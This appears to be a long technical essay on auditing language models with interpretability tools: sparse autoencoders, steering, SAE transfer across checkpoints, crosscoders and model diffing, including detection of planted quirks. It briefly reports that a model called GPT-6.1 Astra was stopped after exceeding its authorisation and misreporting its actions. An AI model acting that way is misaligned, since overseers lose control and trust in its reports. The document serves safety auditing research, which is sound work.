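1. They trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over whole sentences. Each feature stood for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each feature, they fitted a direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token when they added it to the base model's activations.
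3. They let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model read along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the SAE determined which direction to add.

They scored this hybrid by how much of the gap between base and reasoning model it closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

Three of the reasoning models, each from a different developer, share the base Qwen2.5-32B. Their accuracies on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, show how much the relationship between a base model and the models trained from it can vary.

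| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 76 percent on average. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent for distillation, but that figure appears to include QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8 percent. The specific directions mattered. When the team replaced them with random ones of the same size in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the hybrids did worse than the unaided base models. The authors infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation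 also changes the steps. They acknowledge that the figures for distillation may be low partly because they failed to find the right directions.

If the study's conclusion is right, an audit of the base model is more informative about a model later trained with reinforcement learning than about one later trained by distillation, so anyone relying on the audit has to know which method was used. That would be encouraging for OpenAI's reported plan for the Astra base. However, the largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters and all the benchmarks are mathematical, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier-scale run on long tasks with tools.

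Even the 76 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because the hybrid took its timing from the finished reasoning model, which an auditor with only the base model doesn't have. Timing matters a great deal for safety. A base model may well have learned everything it needs to describe its own actions falsely, because people do so in its training text, and the important question is when the finished model will do it. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because it exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions. Those faults look more like faults of timing than like missing or newly acquired skills, although the published accounts aren't enough to confirm this.

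### When the parts are present but the mechanism does not operate

An experiment on backtracking shows the difference between having part of a mechanism and having a working one. Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping midway ("Wait…") to try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and in a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

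They collected the reasoning model's written-out reasoning on 300 prompts and had another language model mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of those points, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. The direction they wanted was a difference of averages:

*v* = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation over the whole sample)

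Adding *v* to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more. Adding *v* to the base model's activations produced no backtracking, even though *v* came from the base model. A direction computed from the reasoning model's activations had no effect on the base model either. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way.

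The push towards backtracking can be simplified to *w* × *r*, where *r* is the reading along *v* and *w* is how strongly later layers respond to it by favouring "Wait". In an invented example, *r* is 5 and *w* is zero in the base model, so there is no push. If fine-tuning leaves *r* at 5 and raises *w* to 0.6, the push becomes 3. A probe measures only *r*, so it would give the same reading in both models. Steering distinguishes them because changing *r* shows whether *w* is above zero.

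Steering is therefore the better test, but it tests only the checkpoint being steered. Suppose an auditor probes and steers a base model to find out whether it hides actions from the user. The auditor might correctly report that the model has a relevant representation and that this representation does not cause concealment. Later training could connect the representation to the output, and the finding about concealment would then no longer hold for the trained model.

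The auditor would also have had trouble finding the direction. Ward and colleagues could find it in the base model because they already had text from the reasoning model, with the backtracking marked. Before the reasoning model exists, an auditor would need transcripts from an earlier product or from another developer's model.

The experiment covers only one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. The direction is active in most of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several inputs to backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model from the same pair and recovered essentially none of the gap between the two models, which fits the idea that this base model lacked a working mechanism. The two papers share authors, so this isn't a fully independent check.

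### Choosing the character that a prompt evokes

A finished assistant answers in roughly the same character whatever the question, but a base model has no such settled character. It continues a document, and the auditor's prompt determines what kind of document it is.

Kissane and colleagues changed the chat prompts for two of the base models they tested. Qwen's base model handled the chat format of its finished version, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the speaker labels slightly. For LLaMA, they removed Vicuna's usual opening sentence, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, so that the base model would not pick up the behaviour from the description.

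That sentence can have a very large effect. A commenter on the post reported testing Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt used plain speaker labels and all of them when it used Vicuna's opening sentence. Many of the refusals with Vicuna's sentence were "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand or to be unable to help. If the test used the same 100 requests, the sampling error on the 13 percent figure is about 7 percentage points either way, far smaller than the 87-point difference between the prompts. Another commenter suggested that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

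A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Auditors should fix a set of prompts before they start, include unhelpful and malicious characters as well as assistants, and report the range of results. Which results matter most depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that the model lacks a capability, auditors should look at the most compliant character. The prompt closest to the finished assistant's format is a better guide to how that assistant will behave, but the developer may not have chosen the format yet. Reading activations does not avoid the problem, because they also depend on the prompt.

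A small amount of training might make a base model answer more consistently. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) test the hypothesis that pretraining already enables models to understand instructions. They fine-tune models on responses with the instructions removed. An auditor could prepare a base model in the same way, but the result would be a new checkpoint, and the auditor would have to show that the fine-tuning had not created whatever the audit found.

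### Safety measured after each stage

The studies so far compare models that other people had trained, often without knowing exactly what was in the data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and added safety material from the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or not at all. Until they added it, they trained the models only on text rated as safe. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and, in one version, a special tag scattered through harmful text.

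The team measured how often the base models complied with harmful requests, then measured again after instruction tuning that included refusal examples, and a third time after one training pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started receiving safety material 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining. Those that never received it were the least safe, so removing harmful text was not enough. Much the same pattern held after instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, starting at around 20 percent worked best, and starting at 0 percent also worked better than starting at 60, although Sam and colleagues still recommend the whole range from 20 to 60 percent overall. A developer who chose between recipes using only the base-model tests could have picked the 60 percent start and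 lost some of the safety benefit in later harmless fine-tuning.

The results support early action, since a choice made during pretraining still affected safety two stages later. But if a developer audits the model at the end of pretraining and then decides to introduce the safety material at the 20 percent point, they would have to repeat the remaining 80 percent of the run, which is 480 billion tokens even for these small models. Auditing an early pretraining checkpoint would leave more time for a repair, but many of the mechanisms that matter may not have formed by then.

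The team also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful text in the models' activations. The separation was cleanest in the models that had received the safety material, including the tags, from the start. These models were not the safest with ordinary sampling, but they were with SafeBeam, a method that develops ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half most likely to produce the harmful-content tag next. The clearer representation therefore improved safety most when the deployed system used it. An auditor who ranked these base models by probe accuracy would have correctly identified the safest one under SafeBeam, but not under ordinary sampling.

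These models are small, and introducing safety material earlier also meant using more of it in total. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of material, which suggests that timing has its own effect.

### What a clean result leaves open

Even a thorough audit that finds no problems in the base model cannot show what later training will add. The studies above suggest where additions can come from. Training on arithmetic gave Goat's circuit about a hundred attention heads that the base model's circuit did not include. In the distilled reasoning models, the additions apparently came from a teacher model, which an audit of the student's base model does not examine.

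OpenAI could have learned very little from a clean audit of the Astra base about whether GPT-6.1 would stay within its authorisation. But if auditors later found a mechanism that made the finished model overstep, they could test whether removing it from the saved base also changed the base's behaviour. If it did, another reinforcement learning run from the same weights would start with the same problem.

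## Reusing base-model interpretability tools on later checkpoints

Auditing a base model produces SAEs fitted to its activations, labels for their features, and probes. These tools may still work on later checkpoints if further training preserves many of the base model's mechanisms. Reuse matters mostly for SAEs, because they take much more compute to train than probes, which auditors can refit for every checkpoint.

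### What a set of SAEs costs

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 base models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and for a few layers of a third with 27 billion. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes). Those activations came from the base models, so anyone training SAEs on a later checkpoint has to generate new ones.

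Training a single SAE takes far less compute. On eight TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about 24 hours once the activations are on disk. The 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs at three places in each. Training one SAE of this size for every place would take the same eight chips about four months. An auditor who needs only one layer can train a new SAE for each checkpoint, but one who wants to follow a computation through the whole model probably can't.

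Newer tools can require more computing resources. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes SAEs that span several layers at once. With the straightforward method, computation grows with the square of the number of layers because the decoder connects every pair of them, so covering four layers takes about 16 times as much computation as covering one. The team found a method that makes computation grow nearly linearly, but the number of SAE weights still grows with the square.

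Suppose a full set of tools costs *C* and a developer wants to inspect *k* checkpoints. New tools for each cost *kC*. If every checkpoint after the first needs only a fraction *f* of the work, the total is

*C*(1 + (*k* − 1)*f*)

With six checkpoints and an illustrative *f* of 0.1, the total is 1.5*C* instead of 6*C*. The fraction *f* has to include the cost of testing whether the old tools still fit. Sometimes they won't, and if a share *q* of the later checkpoints needs a full new set, the expected total becomes *C*(1 + (*k* − 1)(*f* + *q*)). With *q* = 0.2 it is 2.5*C*, less than half the cost of starting again each time, so reuse will usually save money. It is harder to establish whether a reused SAE would miss something that a new one would catch.

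### How to test a base SAE on a later checkpoint

A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Run the later model, replace the activation *h* at one layer with the base SAE's approximation *ĥ*, and let the remaining layers continue from there. The added loss is *L*(*ĥ*) − *L*(*h*), measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.
2. Measure the reconstruction error at the same layer as the fraction of variance left unexplained: the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² divided by the average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the mean activation.
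3. Repeat both measurements at every layer the audit will use, on ordinary web text, on conversations, and on the later model's own answers.
4. For each feature the audit relies on, collect the passages that activate it most in the later model and check that its label still fits.
5. Steer the later model with those features and check that its behaviour changes as the labels predict.

Auditors should run the first three steps on the base model too, since they can't expect an SAE that fits the base model badly to fit a later checkpoint better. If an SAE trained on the later model exists, it provides a second comparison.

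SAEs with similar reconstruction error can raise a model's loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raise loss more than SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP block (the two parts of a transformer layer), even when they leave about the same share of variance unexplained. They suggest that small errors in the residual stream have a larger effect because every later layer depends on it.

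Researchers often convert the added loss into a "loss recovered" score, which can make a poor fit look good:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*_SAE) ÷ (*L*₀ − *L*_clean)

Here *L*_clean is the loss of the untouched model, *L*_SAE is the loss with the SAE inserted, and *L*₀ is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report a clean loss of 1.70 and a zeroed loss of 10.37 for the chat version of Mistral-7B. An SAE that added half a nat to the clean loss would score 94 percent, even though it would raise the model's perplexity by 65 percent. Kissane and colleagues call the zeroed baseline very unrealistic. The added loss in nats is easier to interpret.

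How much an increase in loss matters depends on the type of text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a clean loss of 2.859 for a Gemma model on general text and 0.299 on generated answers to instructions. An increase of 0.02 nats would be less than 1 percent of the first figure and nearly 7 percent of the second, so using the same threshold for all data makes little sense.

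### What the transfer tests have found

An early test by Kissane and colleagues covered one middle layer in each of three pairs of base and chat models. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's loss was almost the same with the base model's SAE as with an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE failed in Gemma v1 2B, where the base and chat weights differed by an unusual amount. Comparing the weights of two checkpoints is therefore a useful check before testing any SAE.

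Even for the two successful pairs, Kissane and colleagues had to leave out tokens with exceptionally large activations. These were less than 1 percent of all tokens, but the SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread. In Mistral's chat version, 53 percent of the omitted tokens were the marker that opens a text and 46 percent were newlines. This could matter for an audit, because researchers who study refusal in Gemma 2 read its activations at the newline that ends the chat template, just before the answer begins. The two observations come from different models, and the omitted tokens may not have mattered for safety, but auditors should check which tokens they discard.

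Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, needed SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but Gemma Scope had them only for the base model. They found that on 409,000 tokens of web text, the base SAE added 0.8631 nats to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's, and concluded that it transfers. The gap of 0.0229 is small, so the SAE fits the chat model about as well as it fits the base model. But it fits neither very well, since the added loss lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token to about 42 percent of its former value in the base model and 41 percent in the chat model.

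The SAE trained on the base model was still useful for intervening on the chat model. Farrell and colleagues picked features that respond to text about biological weapons and set them to negative values whenever they became active. The chat model then answered fewer questions on the subject correctly. Using the directions of random features instead had a much weaker effect, so the directions learned from the base model seem to have kept some of their meaning. In an older Gemma chat model, random features' directions worked just as well as the chosen ones, even though the researchers had trained the SAE on that chat model itself, so training an SAE on the right checkpoint does not guarantee that its feature labels are accurate.

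In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to conversations raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. The change in text therefore did more harm than the change in weights, which suggests that training the SAEs on conversations would recover much of the loss. The Qwen SAEs got only slightly worse at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

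Transfer also seems to depend on depth. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They took SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on its instruction-tuned version, and inserted both kinds into the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two kinds performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE added much more loss, and the gap also appeared when the model was writing answers. The gap could start anywhere after layer 23, since they tested no layers between 23 and 27. Galichin and colleagues would probably have missed a gap this deep in the model, because the deepest layers they tested were only about three-quarters of the way through each model.

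Compression, which developers may apply before deployment, seems less disruptive. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models still worked on the compressed ones, though slightly less well. Setting a quarter of an original SAE's weights to zero gave results comparable to training a new SAE.

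None of these studies tests a model after long reinforcement learning on reasoning or agent tasks. Dream's later version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the others are ordinary chat models or compressed copies. Venhoff and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly reuses a base model's reasoning steps, which gives some reason to expect transfer, but they trained their SAEs on the reasoning models, not on the base models. Auditors should treat transfer to a model with long reinforcement learning of this kind as an open question until they have tested it on that model.

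### Why a good average can hide the feature that matters

Suppose post-training gives a model a feature that the base SAE lacks. The feature is active on one token in 100,000, and losing it costs 2 nats each time. The mean loss then rises by

2 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00002 nats

That is less than a thousandth of the 0.0229 gap in Gemma 2 2B, which counted as successful transfer. The feature may also never activate on the test text. Kissane and colleagues used samples of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. If each token has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of activating the feature, the chance that it never appears is 37 percent in the larger sample and 61 percent in the smaller one.

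A larger sample of random text would contain the feature, but the mean loss would be just as insensitive to it. Auditors need text in which the feature should appear often. If it is active on one token in 50 in a set of harmful requests, the same failure raises the mean loss by 0.04 nats, which is easy to measure. This works only for dangers that auditors can anticipate.

This can happen with features that matter for safety, such as refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, base and chat SAEs gave similar losses on the Gemma chat model. But when the researchers reconstructed the model's refusal direction, the cosine similarity with the original was 0.98 for the chat SAE and only 0.86 for the base SAE. Even when correctly scaled, a reconstruction with cosine similarity *c* misses 1 − *c*² of the direction's squared length, which is 4 percent for the chat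 SAE and 26 percent for the base SAE. The paper describes the chat SAE as only slightly better, which is fair for reconstruction in general, but an auditor studying refusal would want to know how much of the refusal direction the base SAE misses.

An auditor can also pick the wrong features from a base SAE that contains the right ones. Galichin and colleagues used the same base SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In each version, they chose the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. They then removed each approximation from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones.

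| | Features chosen on the base model | Features chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 0.7 | about 0.1 |
| Harmless requests refused after addition | under 5% | about 50% |

Only five features appeared in both lists. Removing the combination of features chosen on the chat model worked about as well as removing the true refusal direction, although its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.51, which leaves 74 percent of the direction's squared length unexplained. The SAE could be reused on the chat model, but the important features had to be selected again.

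The difference may not come entirely from training. The base model received its requests in a plain format, while the chat model received them in its chat template. Base models' refusals depend heavily on the prompt, so a format closer to the template might have produced more overlap. Either way, an auditor who reuses a base SAE should select the features again on the checkpoint being audited.

### Checking what the features mean

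Galichin and colleagues attribute the reusable SAE and the changed list to what they call feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly keeps the same set of features but changes when each one is active. To test this, they ran base and chat models on the same web text and examined tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens was between 13 and 17 percent. The base SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well on these tokens, but with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active at a time, about 18 to 67 were the same in both models.

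Feature drift explains these results well, but fine-tuning may still create new features. The evidence is based on average reconstruction, which a rare new feature would barely affect. Auditors can use feature drift to decide what to check first, but it doesn't justify ending the search for new features.

If a feature activates on different text after training, its old label may be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how easily a label can mislead even when the checkpoint hasn't changed. They selected features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on other text, which is the usual way to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated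 between 45 and 90 percent of the features. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

The definition is strict, and a feature that responds to the word "wait" could still be useful in a monitor. But the paper's mathematical explanation suggests a more general problem with SAEs. In the simplified case it analyses, the sparsity penalty λ reduces every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. If λ is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15. A cue word that contributes a strength of 1 along one direction falls to 0.85, while a reasoning process with the same total squared strength, spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each, falls to zero in all of them. Retraining the SAE on a later checkpoint would not fix this,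 because the penalty would remain.

Features can also behave differently on new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma 2 SAE features that indicate whether the model recognises a question as answerable. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, these features' performance ranged from almost random to better than residual-stream probes. An auditor who moves to a later checkpoint usually also switches from web text to conversations or agent transcripts, so a feature's label may fail because of the new data rather than the new weights. Running the same text through both checkpoints separates the two causes.

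### Persona features, and the checkpoints developers choose

Reuse is most promising when the dangerous concept already exists in the base model. OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful material. According to Galichin and colleagues, the paper identified "misaligned persona" features that were already present in base models and that the fine-tuning amplified. If a base SAE captures such a feature, auditors can label it before post-training begins and track its activation at each checkpoint, without needing to predict which harmful dataset or reward might strengthen it.

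This is good evidence that features persist, but the researchers were explaining misalignment they already knew about, so it doesn't show how often auditors would pick out the right feature in advance from tens of thousands. It also doesn't help with a concept that post-training creates, because a base SAE may have no feature for it.

Google's choices suggest that its researchers want tools trained on both base and instruction-tuned models. For the first Gemma Scope, they trained SAEs on only three layers of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-weight model, for comparison. The release page for *Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for every layer of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Auditors of those models therefore don't have to assume that single-layer SAEs transfer from the base model. They may still need to check whether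 multi-layer tools transfer, because one family of these covers only the base models.

Researchers don't always use a matching SAE when one exists. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) applied a base-model SAE to layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma Scope includes SAEs of the same width trained on that layer of the instruction-tuned model. The base-model SAE may have been adequate for studying reasoning in different languages, but auditors would need to justify using it in a safety audit.

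### Cheaper repairs and when to retrain

When a base SAE fits a later model imperfectly, the simplest repair is to continue training it on that model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens, 0.6 percent of the 800 million they had used to train a chat SAE from scratch. The repaired SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, used fewer features per token, and could handle the exceptionally large activations that had caused trouble before. Counting only training tokens, *f* is about 0.006, so tools for six checkpoints would require 1.03*C*.

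That figure leaves out testing. The researchers used general web text rather than conversations for the repair, and they didn't check whether people could still interpret the features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear only about 50 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 8,000 times in 800 million. Auditors who care about rare behaviour should add text in which it occurs. For a reasoning model or an agent, that text should include the model's own reasoning and records of its tool use. Auditors should also compare each important feature's direction before and after the repair, since a feature whose direction has changed a lot needs a new label.

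Training from scratch on less data is a more compute-intensive compromise. Galichin and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what they used for the base SAEs, and the chat SAEs still reconstructed the chat models better than the base SAEs did. If SAEs trained this way were good enough for an audit, *f* would be 0.25 and six checkpoints would require 2.25*C*.

A different method could help when a developer replaces the base model, perhaps with one of a different size. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit a simple map (a matrix and a constant shift) between the residual streams of two models and use it to carry an SAE's weights from the smaller to the larger. Starting from the transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model, though this saves less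 than continued training on the same model.

A full retrain is justified when the base SAE fails as badly as it did on Gemma v1, or when a repair that takes little compute still leaves a known safety direction poorly reconstructed. Auditors should be especially wary of base SAEs at the deepest layers, though they can retrain at just one of those layers if it is the only one they need. The decision also depends on the safety claim. A base SAE is probably enough to support the claim that a particular inherited feature is still present, provided it passes the test on that feature. To support the claim that post-training created no hidden objective, auditors should train SAEs on the finished model, using its own transcripts, because the concept they are looking for may not have existed when the base SAE was trained.

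## Auditing the difference between two checkpoints

An SAE trained on the finished model gives auditors tens of thousands of features to label, and post-training probably created only a small share of them. Auditors who already trust an earlier checkpoint could save time by examining only what has changed since. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this with software review. When somebody updates a million-line program, reviewers use a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines that changed and read only those. Anthropic hopes that a similar tool for models would also find problems that nobody had thought to test for.

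The argument assumes that the auditors can trust the reference model, that later training has changed little, and that any danger lies in what changed. Anthropic illustrates it with an editor who checks the new edition of an encyclopedia against the current, trusted one, and reads only the new entries because new errors can't be anywhere else. That works for an encyclopedia because its entries don't act on each other. Models are more like programs, where a harmless-looking new line can call an old function that nothing had used before. A reviewer who reads only the new line will miss a bug in the old function.

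A software diff lists exactly which lines changed. A similar list of changed weights could be as long as the model and would mean nothing to a reader, because fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly. Researchers therefore compare activations or outputs, but these comparisons can miss real changes and show ones that never happened.

The size of the change between two checkpoints depends on the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect fine-tuning to have limited effects because it usually takes far less computing than pretraining. That expectation is reasonable for the chat models they study but less safe for long reinforcement learning runs such as Olmo 3.1's. Even a modest change may leave auditors a lot to examine. Anthropic says one comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to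 one model, of which only a few may matter for safety.

### Crosscoders and false new features

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It works like an SAE that covers two models at once:

1. Run the old and new models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, *h*_old and *h*_new.
2. An encoder turns the two activations into a single list of feature strengths *f*ⱼ, nearly all of them zero.
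3. A decoder holds two directions for each feature, *o*ⱼ for the old model and *n*ⱼ for the new one. Leaving out a constant, it approximates the activations as *ĥ*_old = Σ *f*ⱼ*o*ⱼ and *ĥ*_new = Σ *f*ⱼ*n*ⱼ.

In the original version, training minimises

‖*h*_old − *ĥ*_old‖² + ‖*h*_new − *ĥ*_new‖² + λ Σ *f*ⱼ(‖*o*ⱼ‖ + ‖*n*ⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models, and the third makes the crosscoder pay for each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its directions. If only the new model uses a feature, *o*ⱼ does nothing to reduce the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore measure how new a feature is by comparing the two lengths (the decoder norms):

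score = ½ × [1 + (‖*n*ⱼ‖ − ‖*o*ⱼ‖) ÷ max(‖*n*ⱼ‖, ‖*o*ⱼ‖)]

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5. If *n*ⱼ has length 2 and *o*ⱼ has length 0.2, the score is 0.95. Minder and colleagues count a feature as belonging only to the new model if it scores 0.9 or more, which means that its old direction is at most a fifth as long as its new one.

Researchers trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The norm measure classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them also existed in the base model. The loss function produces such false positives in two ways.

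One error is complete shrinkage. The penalty reduces every contribution and removes the smallest ones, as in an ordinary SAE. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 again, and a concept contributes 1.0 to the new model's activation and 0.1 to the old model's. The crosscoder keeps 0.85 in the new model and nothing in the old one, so a concept that training made ten times stronger looks as if training created it. The missing 0.1 becomes part of the old model's reconstruction error.

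The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. The penalty is *f*(‖*o*‖ + ‖*n*‖) for a single shared feature and *f*‖*o*‖ + *f*‖*n*‖ for a feature in the old model alone plus one in the new model alone. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the "new" feature and the "lost" one pointed in exactly the same direction.

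Auditors can check for both by calculating how much of a supposedly new feature's direction they would have to add to explain the old model's reconstruction error, and how much to explain its reconstructed activation. If the feature is new, it explains almost nothing in the error and relatively little in the reconstruction.

A better remedy is to use a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features directly instead of penalizing length. For each batch of *m* tokens, it keeps the *m* × *k* largest values of *f*ⱼ(‖*o*ⱼ‖ + ‖*n*ⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero, so an average of *k* features are active per token (100 in the Gemma experiment). Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a weak *o*ⱼ to zero, and two features for one concept take up two of the limited places when one would be enough. Most of the features that scored as new with this version passed both checks.

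The choice of loss matters to an auditor who has time to read only some of the features. To test which features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own predictions. They looked mainly at the start of each answer, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of the features closed 50 percent of the gap there, and the lower-scoring half only 6 percent. With the original loss, the lower-scoring half closed more of the gap than the higher-scoring half, so an auditor who read the highest-scoring features first would have started with the less important ones.

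A crosscoder can separate triggers for refusal that a single refusal direction would merge. One of the new features is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. 40 percent of the new features are active mostly on the chat template's marker tokens. Some of the transfer tests left such tokens out because the SAEs reconstruct them badly, and auditors who do the same could miss much of what chat training added.

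Even a perfect review of the crosscoder's features would miss part of the difference between the checkpoints. Adding all the features closed 59 percent of the gap over full answers, and adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

### Other ways to isolate a change in activations

Bricken and colleagues proposed stage-wise diffing in 2024, which needs only an ordinary SAE. The auditor continues training the old model's SAE on the new model's activations and compares each feature's direction before and after. Kissane and colleagues used the same kind of continued training to repair Mistral's SAE. If a feature's direction was (0.6, 0.8) and becomes (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the old label probably still fits. If it becomes (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6 and the auditor needs to examine the feature again. *Multimodal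 Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the method to language models extended to handle images, and notes that both models must share an architecture and vocabulary. Directions can also move because the continued training uses different text. As a control, the auditor can continue training a second copy of the original SAE on the old model's activations for the same text, and discount any movement that appears there too.

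An auditor can also train an SAE directly on the difference δ = *h*_new − *h*_old. Whatever the two checkpoints have in common cancels, so every feature in the SAE describes a change. But the subtraction also discards the starting value. If δ is 3 units along the refusal direction, the value might have gone from 0 to 3 or from 6 to 9, which would have very different implications for a safety argument. The auditor has to check the original activations to tell which change occurred.

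Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They argue that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because a rare, weak change hardly affects reconstruction, so the limited places for active features go to common concepts that both models share. Their version sets aside 20 percent of the features as shared and makes the others predict the difference, by adding this term to the loss:

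‖(*h*_new − *h*_old) − Σ *f*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the unshared features. To make the difference stand out, the old model answers 100,000 general prompts and the new model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, each with a planted quirk such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each organism, they took the three unshared features that scored as most specific to the new model, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most. In all ten organisms, at least one of the three features explained the quirk. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

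They also report no false positives, but they count a false positive as an organism on which the method found nothing useful, which most people would call a miss. By the ordinary definition there were many false positives, because in most cases only the top feature of the three candidates affected the behaviour. That is tolerable when the auditor has only three features to check. They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and no feature stood out. This is reassuring, but identical copies produce identical activations on any text. Two models that differ only in some harmless way would be a harder test, and closer to what an auditor faces.

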